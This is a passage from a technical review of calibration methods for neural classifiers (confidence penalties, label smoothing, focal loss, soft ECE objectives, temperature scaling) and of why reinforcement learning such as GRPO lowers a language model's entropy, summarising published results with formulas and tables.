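Pereyra and colleagues found that β = 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 and β = 1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, the penalty gave an error rate of 1.17%, compared with 1.28% for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding the penalty to dropout on CIFAR-10 cut the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%, but it gave no improvement when they also trained on randomly altered copies of the images. These accuracy gains don't imply better calibration. On MNIST, the loss pulled confidence towards 0.48, even though the network was right almost 99% of the time.

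A constant penalty also acts early in training, when we want the network to learn quickly. Pereyra and colleagues therefore proposed a version that applies only when entropy is below a threshold Γ:

loss = −log p_y + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

Their printed formula has a minus sign before β, which would reward low entropy, but their description requires a plus. Below the threshold, this penalty has the same slope as the ordinary one, so a weak penalty can't hold entropy at Γ. The final entropy is the lower of Γ and the entropy the ordinary penalty would have produced. To hold it at 0.50 nats with ten classes, β must be at least 0.24. In early experiments the threshold made training converge faster, but the researchers mostly used the simpler version to avoid tuning a second number. Entropy floors in reinforcement learning use the same idea.

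### Softening the labels

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the target. It moves a share ε of the probability from the label to a uniform distribution over all K classes:

smoothed target = (1 − ε) × original target + ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target, so the minimiser has entropy

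−0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.50 nats

The loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.91/0.01) = 4.5, and a larger margin raises it. This sets a target for entropy rather than a lower limit, so training lowers a confidence of 0.99 towards 0.91 and raises a confidence of 0.80 towards it. The target is the same for a sharp photograph of a ship and for a blurred one that could show a ship or a lorry.

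Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Pereyra and colleagues showed that label smoothing penalises the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's output, while the confidence penalty penalises the divergence in the opposite direction. The label smoothing term grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero, whereas the confidence penalty's term can't exceed log K, where K is the number of classes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes label smoothing as a soft version of a constraint that all logits be equal.

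In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) compared label smoothing with temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature to held-out data. Both methods greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE).

| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
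| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

In machine translation, label smoothing improved a standard quality score but worsened negative log-likelihood (NLL) at every temperature tested. NLL can worsen without expected calibration error (ECE) worsening, because ECE checks only the confidence in the top choice.

### Giving confident examples less weight

Focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the label:

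loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Setting γ to zero gives cross-entropy. With a fixed label, focal loss is still lowest at a probability of 1, so unlike label smoothing it doesn't put a limit on the best margin. It works by slowing training on examples the network already fits. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that its gradient in the last layer is the cross-entropy gradient times

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

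With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 when the label has probability 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and only 0.004 at 0.9. Training therefore raises a low label probability faster than cross-entropy would, but almost stops raising it once the label has most of the probability. If γ is 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes already at a probability of about 0.5, and training can fail.

When inputs of the same kind can have different labels, focal loss favours less confident predictions than cross-entropy does. Mukhoti and colleagues found that, for two classes, the prediction that minimises focal loss is closer to 0.5 than the true probability, which minimises cross-entropy, and so has higher entropy. In the 90% example, γ = 3 doubles the entropy, from 0.33 to 0.65 nats.

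In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that with more than two classes, the minimiser can be overconfident when many classes are plausible, though it is still underconfident whenever its highest probability is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 3, it is always overconfident if its highest probability is below about 0.09, unless the plausible classes are exactly tied. They also proved that the minimiser still ranks the classes correctly, and that dividing each probability by g and rescaling the results to add up to 1 recovers the true distribution. In the 90% example, this turns 0.65 back into 0.90.

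A real network may not need that correction because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest, focal loss offsets the overconfidence of deep networks. On CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues' 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.175 with cross-entropy, 0.078 with label smoothing and 0.051 with focal loss at γ = 3, at similar error rates. But focal loss can also make a network underconfident. On a set of film reviews, the same focal loss raised ECE from 0.074 to 0.161, and the best temperature of 0.5 showed that the network was underconfident.

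### Maximum entropy with constraints

The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies some known facts. With no facts beyond the list of classes, that distribution is uniform. If we number the classes and fix the average number at μ, it takes the form

pₖ ∝ exp(−λk)

where the constant λ is chosen to make the average equal μ. Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024), in *MaxEnt Loss*, added constraints of this kind to focal loss. One version constrains the average class number, another its variance and a third both. Each uses a value computed from the whole training set and one computed for the example's own class. With ten equally common classes numbered 0 to 9, the overall average is 4.5 and the variance is 8.25.

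A weakness of this approach is its use of class numbers, which are usually arbitrary. If "aeroplane" is 0 and "ship" is 8, an average of 4 has no meaning, and renumbering the classes would change the loss. The constraints make more sense for ordered classes, such as the stages of a disease. The method still did well in tests on altered images, which are relevant to the dispute over correction discussed below.

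### Training on calibration error itself

Ordinary ECE is a poor training loss because each prediction belongs wholly to one bin. A small change in confidence usually leaves the prediction in the same bin, so bin membership gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), let each prediction belong partly to every bin. Its share in bin j is

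uⱼ(c) ∝ exp(−(c − ξⱼ)²/T)

where c is the confidence, ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and T sets how far the bins overlap. The shares add up to 1. Soft-binned ECE (SB-ECE) then compares each confidence with the accuracy of the bins it belongs to:

SB-ECE = [(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ uⱼ(cᵢ) |Aⱼ − cᵢ|^r]^(1/r)

Here Aⱼ is the weighted accuracy in bin j, and r controls how heavily large gaps count. In principle, any calibrated classifier minimises this term, including one that always gives the same confidence, so the researchers added it to an ordinary loss that rewards telling the classes apart.

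They also tested a second calibration term, soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty (S-AvUC). It sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether their entropy is high, with a gradual boundary between low and high entropy. The term is lowest when every right answer has low entropy and every wrong one has high entropy, so it rewards separating right answers from wrong ones more than matching a particular accuracy.

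In the paper's best-known result, combining S-AvUC with focal loss in a large ResNet cut ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82%, with a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. These figures are averages over ten runs.

| Loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 0.0910 | 0.0536 |
| Focal | 78.3% | 0.0466 | 0.0647 |
| Focal with SB-ECE | 78.6% | 0.0230 | 0.0516 |
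| Focal with S-AvUC | 78.1% | 0.0157 | 0.0415 |

These values come from a variant of ECE that gives large gaps more weight, so they can't be compared with values in other papers. Focal loss alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. Temperature scaling made all three focal-loss networks worse, because the usual method chooses the temperature that minimizes NLL rather than calibration error.

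The gains were smaller on ImageNet. Adding S-AvUC to cross-entropy reduced ECE from 0.0381 to 0.0226, about the same as the 0.0217 from temperature scaling alone.

Another problem is that a calibration term gives no protection against overconfidence on new data when the network classifies every training example correctly. Training accuracy is then 100%, so the term is lowest at a confidence of 1. Karandikar and colleagues developed a separate procedure, interleaved training, for networks that memorise their training data.

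### Margins that hold up nearby

CalMO, the loss that Morosini and colleagues designed from their bound on ECE, doesn't penalise confidence as such. Its target is the robust margin, the smallest margin among all inputs within a short distance of the original. A network can have a huge margin on a training photograph and lose it when a few pixels change slightly, and large margins of this fragile kind tell us little about similar new photographs. The loss is

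cross-entropy + λᵣ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + λₛ ‖∇ₓ margin‖²

The altered image x′ is a nearby version of x found by a short search for the change that most increases the loss. The KL term penalises the difference between the predictions for x and x′. The last term penalises margins that change quickly as the image changes. It also discourages scaling up the logits, because doubling every logit quadruples this term.

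They repeated their test of four optimisers on a 20-layer ResNet with CalMO, using the same untuned penalty weights throughout.

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

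The improvement was largest for Muon, the optimiser with the most extreme training margins. Muon needed both added terms, since either one alone left its ECE at 0.046 or higher. For the other three optimisers, one term alone gave a slightly lower ECE than the full loss, and SAM's improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The search for x′ adds three gradient computations to every step. Morosini and colleagues compared CalMO with cross-entropy and with its own parts, but not with temperature scaling, so it is unknown whether CalMO works better than that correction, which takes little compute.

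Another approach changes the weight update instead of the loss. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removed the part of each layer's gradient that is parallel to its current weights. In networks where scaling the weights only scales the logits, that part changes confidence without changing any answers. Hedges proved that a simplified version of the method converges to a point where only scaling the weights could reduce the loss further.

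In 20 pairs of runs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the change left accuracy the same and raised entropy from 0.208 to 0.224 nats. ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.161, a drop small enough to be chance, and after temperature scaling it was 0.015 with either method. In a wider network, ECE fell more clearly, from 0.14 to 0.12, over five pairs of runs. The weights in the 20-pair experiment ended up equally large with and without the change, so smaller weights can't explain the higher entropy there.

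### Are these networks harder to correct afterwards?

The main objection to penalising confidence during training is that adjusting it afterwards with a single number may work better. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang trained networks with several losses, then corrected their confidence using either temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, or histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data. The table gives their average results over five runs.

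| Data | Loss | Accuracy | ECE | After temperature scaling | After binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal | 87.8% | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 0.195 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 63.7% | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
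| CIFAR-100 | Focal | 60.4% | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.018 |

Cross-entropy was by far the worst before correction and the best, or level with the best, afterwards.

Wang and colleagues argue that penalising confidence erases information about which examples are hard. They recorded when the network learned each training example, since networks tend to learn easy ones first. The examples' highest logits covered a wide range with cross-entropy, but with label smoothing they fell in a narrow range that hardly distinguished examples learned early from those learned late.

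Suppose a two-class network is right on 99% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones. If its confidences are 0.9999 and 0.94, it is overconfident on both, but halving the logits gives about 0.99 and 0.80. If its confidence is instead 0.90 on both kinds, no later adjustment of that number can give them different confidences.

Müller and colleagues had already found that label smoothing packed the internal representations of each class into tight clusters, which removed information about how much an example resembled other classes. This harmed distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one's probabilities. In one test on MNIST, label smoothing lowered the large network's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59%, but the small network's rose from 0.74% to 0.91%.

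However, lost information doesn't fully explain the corrected ECE values. The network with confidence 0.90 on everything can't separate easy inputs from hard ones, but if half the inputs were easy, it would still be nearly calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.005. On CIFAR-10, binning also removed most of label smoothing's disadvantage, so part of the problem must be that a single temperature is too rigid a correction for these networks.

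The experiment's design also favours cross-entropy after correction. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its ECE before correction. For focal loss, this led to a γ so high that it lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on these two collections and by almost 14 on a collection of newsgroup posts. They also found that the best strength falls as a network becomes more accurate, so a setting tuned on one dataset may fail on another.

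Other studies support the objection for label smoothing but not consistently for focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues tested 11 combinations of dataset and network. After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all 11. Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 when it used γ = 5 for examples whose correct label had a predicted probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest, although some of the differences were tiny.

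Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, made eight such comparisons on four image datasets. Label smoothing was again worse than standard training every time. Focal loss was better than standard training on CIFAR-100, with a corrected ECE of about 0.012 compared with 0.027, but worse on the other three datasets.

### Turning the penalty around

If reducing confidence erases useful information, increasing it might preserve more. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss:

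loss = −(1 + p_y)^γ log p_y

Inverse focal loss puts more weight on examples the network already classifies confidently, so it usually made the uncorrected network more overconfident. After temperature scaling, it was better calibrated than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy did well on photographs of house numbers, an easier task, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on newsgroup posts. With binning, inverse focal loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10 or the house numbers. A more overconfident network can therefore end up better calibrated after correction, but these results don't show that greater overconfidence generally helps.

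### Over-compressed representations

Wang and Zhang looked for the lost information inside the network, mainly by varying weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) before temperature scaling, up to a point, as Guo and colleagues had also found. But the ECE after temperature scaling kept rising as decay increased.

To find where this happened, they froze a trained network's lower layers, trained a linear classifier on each layer's output and corrected it with temperature scaling. The expected calibration error (ECE) after this correction fell through the lower and middle layers, then rose sharply in the last few. In an 18-layer ResNet, going from the 15th layer to the 17th raised average accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points but greatly increased the corrected ECE.

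Those last layers also kept less information about the input. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from each layer's output, and the error jumped near the last layers, especially with strong weight decay. They concluded that overtrained last layers compress the representation too much.

This evidence is correlational, but they also tested a remedy. Progressively layer-peeled training freezes the top layers first and works downwards, so the top layers train less. On CIFAR-100, it reduced corrected ECE from 0.026 to 0.009 in one set of runs and from 0.027 to 0.011 in another. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.5% in the first set and fell from 74.6% to 74.2% in the second. These results support their account, although freezing layers affects more than compression.

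### When new data differ from the training data

Supporters of calibration during training reply that the quality of a correction depends on the held-out data used to choose it. A temperature chosen on clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones. Karandikar and colleagues tested this with CIFAR images altered by noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity. Several losses designed for calibration had lower ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling, and the advantage persisted as the damage increased.

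S-AvUC and SB-ECE did best on ordinary CIFAR test images, but focal loss and MMCE, an older calibration term that doesn't use bins, did better on damaged ones. On altered versions of ImageNet, S-AvUC had the lowest ECE. Karandikar and colleagues therefore did not recommend a single method for shifted data.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested a more extreme change by training networks on CIFAR-10 and then showing them images of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. They used the entropy of the output to tell these images from ordinary test images. For a 110-layer ResNet, AUROC was 0.62 with cross-entropy, 0.60 after temperature scaling and 0.97 with focal loss. For a wider network, cross-entropy already reached 0.97 and focal loss reached 0.98, so the benefit of focal loss can depend heavily on the network.

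Neo and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses on damaged and naturally varied images, without correcting their confidence after training. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 0.145 for cross-entropy, 0.093 for focal loss, 0.164 for inverse focal loss and 0.087 for the maximum-entropy loss with a constraint on the average. On satellite photographs, inverse focal loss had a lower ECE (0.157) than cross-entropy (0.398) and focal loss (0.331), while a maximum-entropy loss reached 0.046. These results don't settle whether correcting the cross-entropy networks after training would have been enough.

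### Choosing between them

When held-out data resemble the data the classifier will meet, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling is the sensible default. The scaling step takes little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, and the combination usually does at least as well as label smoothing. A special loss is worth adopting for calibration only if it beats this combination, not just uncorrected cross-entropy.

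Label smoothing is still reasonable when it improves accuracy or translation quality, or when there are no held-out data for a correction. Without held-out data, ε should reflect the accuracy we expect, since a target of 0.91 suits a classifier that is right about 91% of the time. Label smoothing is a poor choice for a network whose probabilities will be used to train another network.

Focal loss and the soft calibration terms are most useful when the data are likely to shift and a fixed temperature may fail. Methods rank differently on different datasets, so the choice should rest on tests with the kinds of change we expect, such as blur or photographs from a different hospital. CalMO is worth trying with Muon on small image tasks if the extra computation is acceptable. The thresholded confidence penalty is suitable when the only aim is to prevent near-zero entropy, but the designer chooses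 its threshold by judgement, and that threshold doesn't reflect how often the classifier is right.

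## Why does reinforcement learning lower a language model's entropy?

Reinforcement learning lowers a model's entropy when most of the responses it rewards are ones the model already produces often. This is usually true because a base model's more probable answers are more often right. Part of the fall in entropy therefore comes from the model learning which answers are right. But training also concentrates probability on some of the equally correct responses, though this doesn't increase the reward. How much entropy falls depends on the algorithm, on numerical precision and possibly on how long the model was fine-tuned beforehand.

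### From a reward to an update

A policy-gradient method reinforces each response according to its advantage, which is its reward minus some average reward. The gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J = E[Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)]

Here π is the policy, yₜ is the token at position t and Aₜ is that token's advantage. A step along this gradient makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

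GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as

A = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight responses are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If six of the eight are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

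Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if it had no effect on whether the answer was right. GRPO commonly makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping stops a token from contributing once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, typically above 1.2 or below 0.8.

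### The covariance rule

To see how an update changes entropy, treat each possible answer as a single choice with its own logit. If the logits change by small amounts dzₐ, softmax changes the probabilities by

dpₐ = pₐ (dzₐ − average dz)

where the average is weighted by the probabilities. The changes dpₐ add up to zero, so the change in entropy simplifies to −Σ dpₐ log pₐ. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

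dH = −Σ pₐ (dzₐ − average dz) log pₐ = −Cov(log p, dz)

The covariance is positive when the answers with higher probabilities also tend to have larger increases in their logits.

The last step is to find dz. The simplest case is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the distribution instead of how far it moves the parameters. It changes each logit by η times the answer's advantage, where η is the step size, so

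ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

Entropy therefore falls when likely answers have above-average rewards and rises when unlikely ones do. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, which builds on earlier work by Liu, to explain entropy collapse. The rule is an approximation for small steps, and it assumes that changing one answer's logit doesn't change the others, which isn't true of a network whose answers share parameters.

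For example, a model might give three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.80 nats, and then be trained with one natural-gradient step of size 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Right answer | Advantages | New probabilities | Entropy from the rule | Exact entropy |
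|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Second | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rise in the last row is temporary. If training continues with the same step size, entropy peaks at 0.99 nats after three steps. After ten steps, it falls to 0.25 nats, and the third answer has a probability of 0.94. An unlikely right answer delays the fall in entropy, but if it is the only right answer, entropy still ends near zero.

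The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each logit's change by the answer's probability, because a policy rarely samples an unlikely answer and so rarely reinforces it. In the same example, entropy falls to 0.75 nats if the first answer is right and rises only to 0.82 if the third is. The fall is about three times as large as the rise, compared with about twice as large under the natural gradient.

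### Why the covariance is usually positive

When a model's probabilities already carry information about which answers are right, its likely answers earn above-average rewards. As the previous sections explained, base models are often well calibrated in this way. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a model will tend to lose entropy even under RLOO, which updates the policy only once per batch of responses. A base model's good calibration can therefore contribute to its later entropy collapse.

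Cui and colleagues checked the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with one update per batch. They treated each whole response as one choice and tracked the covariance alongside the change in entropy. The two curves had similar shapes. The covariance was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the model's most probable responses were less reliably correct.

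At the first training step, updates that lower entropy and updates that raise it almost cancelled, but the first kind slightly outweighed the second, which was enough to start the decline. Cui and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the covariance at that step. The average over all tokens was only 0.003, but the half with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654, so a few tokens have a very large influence. These figures are only a rough guide, because they compare tokens across a whole batch, whereas the rule requires comparing them within each context.

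Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, observed the same imbalance over time. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they estimated how much each token's update raised or lowered entropy. The sum of these estimates was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, as entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 nats. The sum then approached zero as entropy settled near zero.

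In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This fits the covariance rule. Most tokens a policy samples were already likely, so reinforcing a right response mostly makes likely tokens likelier. Penalising a wrong response makes its likely tokens less likely. Jin and colleagues also found that less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy, even when the number of problems was the same.

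### Is accuracy bought with entropy?

Cui and colleagues reported that accuracy and entropy followed a simple formula during training:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is average token entropy on training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The fits cover 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families. The tasks were mathematics and programming, and the training runs used no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

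When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and the formula's constants changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family.

When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy is b − a, the highest value the formula allows. Most of the gain comes well before that point. For example, a fall in entropy from 0.50 to 0.05 nats brings 92% of the improvement that a fall from 0.50 to zero would bring. In the 11 runs, on average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

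A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that accuracy depends on losing entropy. In these runs, entropy fell quickly and accuracy rose quickly before both levelled off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Testing for a causal link requires changing entropy on its own.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. If Cui and colleagues' formula applied to this run, accuracy should have returned to its starting value when entropy did.

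The relationship between entropy and accuracy also varied between tasks. The formula implies a rank correlation of −1. Jin and colleagues measured −0.89 on a programming benchmark, but 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. They had trained the models only on mathematics, so the formula fit best on a task outside the training data.

Other evidence is mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) contrasts studies that try to prevent entropy collapse with one that improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that accuracy in mathematics was worse both when entropy collapsed and when it grew out of control. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with higher entropy over the whole of training tended to have higher test accuracy, while differences in entropy confined to the last steps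 hardly mattered.

Cui and colleagues cautioned that their formula may not be universal. When they limited updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 45.8% to as much as 52.2%, and entropy was well above that of ordinary GRPO. The formula is therefore useful for forecasting unmodified runs like those they studied, but later work doesn't support treating it as a general law or its ceiling as a limit on reinforcement learning.

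### Why GRPO loses more entropy than other algorithms

Petrenko and colleagues compared several algorithms on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model does everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Algorithm | Main feature | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | one update per batch | much smaller loss than GRPO |
| GRPO | two passes over each batch, in smaller portions | loss of nearly 90% |
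| LOOP | like GRPO, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation | very similar to GRPO |
| DAPO | like LOOP, but lets token probabilities rise further before clipping | much smaller loss, and sometimes uncontrolled growth |
| GSPO | like DAPO, but clips whole responses | much smaller loss |

The similarity of GRPO and LOOP suggests that dividing by the standard deviation isn't the main problem. RLOO and LOOP calculate advantages in the same way, but LOOP makes several updates from each batch. Petrenko and colleagues argue that this reuse amplifies the collapse, because the policy keeps moving in response to the same advantages. Clipping limits this movement, and the limits in DAPO and GSPO let probabilities rise further than they can fall, so unlikely tokens can gain more before clipping stops them.

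Jin and colleagues found support for the point about reuse when they made one, two or four updates per batch with everything else fixed. With GRPO's usual limits, more updates made entropy fall faster. With a higher upper limit, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates therefore seem to strengthen whichever trend is already present. They also increased the training reward, but raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than one percentage point.

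Xu and colleagues found that reusing batches mattered less. In their experiments, entropy collapsed almost exactly as fast when GRPO made one update per batch as when it made eight. This is compatible with the covariance rule, which predicts a loss of entropy from the first update, but it conflicts with the idea that making only one update per batch prevents collapse. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Xu and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLOO omits. In their main experiments, they also gave the single-update methods a learning rate almost three times as high, so making fewer updates didn't proportionally reduce how much the model changed. No experiment described here shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

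Rounding can affect entropy as much as the choice of algorithm does. Many training systems store a model's outputs in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues proved that rounding log-probabilities this way makes the ratio of new to old probability too high on average. This tends to lower entropy, because tokens whose probability is rising reach the ratio's upper limit too early and tokens whose probability is falling reach its lower limit too late.

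In their AppWorld experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed when they trained it with DAPO under the usual settings. When they removed this rounding and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly instead. They concluded that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been numerical artefacts. Comparisons of algorithms are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

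### Long fine-tuning beforehand

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, using the same NLL loss as in the first stage of training. Repeated passes over a small set of solutions can raise the probabilities of their exact tokens, much as longer training enlarges a classifier's margins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) investigates whether this leaves too little variety in the model's answers for GRPO.

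They fine-tuned two open programming models on 5,000 problems for different lengths of time, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The results below are averages over three runs. Pass@1 is the average share of samples that are correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct.

| Model | Passes over the solutions | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
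|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For the Qwen model, longer fine-tuning improved pass@1 but made the later GRPO run worse. A developer who chose the version with the highest pass@1, as is common, would have picked the worst starting point for GRPO. GRPO also widened the entropy gap between versions. In a small probe during training, entropy fell by 37% for the version with the least fine-tuning and by 78% for the version with the most.

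Aphale and Liu explain the failure by the lack of contrast within groups. If each response is right with probability p and a group has g responses, the expected variance of its rewards is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

This is largest at p = 0.5 and goes to zero when success is very rare or almost certain. With eight responses per group, more than half of all groups contain only wrong responses once p falls below about 0.083. In one run of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model, pass@1 dropped to 0.020 during GRPO. At that rate, 85% of groups contain no correct response and produce no gradient.

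Fine-tuning cut the DeepSeek model's entropy by more than half, but GRPO worked about equally well from every version. The model's success rate stayed well above 0.083, and at the lowest starting value, 0.351, only about 3% of groups would have identical rewards. This fits the explanation based on reward variance and means that lower entropy alone didn't cause the failure.

The Qwen results have other weaknesses as evidence about entropy. The version with 3.8 passes had slightly more entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9, but did worse under GRPO. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only for the first token of the response, which may be a poor guide to the variety of complete programs. Vanishing gradients would explain why the model stopped improving, but not why its success rate fell. Aphale and Liu point to leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay to explain the fall.

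The size of the effect also depends on the evaluation. The table shows the best pass@10 each version reached in regular tests with 20 samples per problem. In a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples, the gap was much smaller, with pass@10 after GRPO at 0.597 for the version with one pass and 0.553 for the version with 5.8. Both had scored higher before GRPO, at 0.663 and 0.700 respectively. The study gives a good reason to check entropy and success rates before starting GRPO, but it tested only one model family, which isn't enough to establish a general rule about overtraining.

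### Does the objective require a single response?

Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse in entropy to the training objective. They state that, without an explicit entropy term, any optimal policy gives probability 1 to a single correct response. If this were true, perfect training would always remove all variety from the model's responses.

For one prompt, the objective is the total probability of the correct responses:

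J = Σ π(y), summed over every correct response y

Suppose responses A and B are correct and C is wrong. Policies that assign A, B and C probabilities of (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) all have J = 1, but their entropies are 0, 0.69 and 0.33 nats. Maximizing J requires giving C zero probability, but any split between A and B yields the same J.

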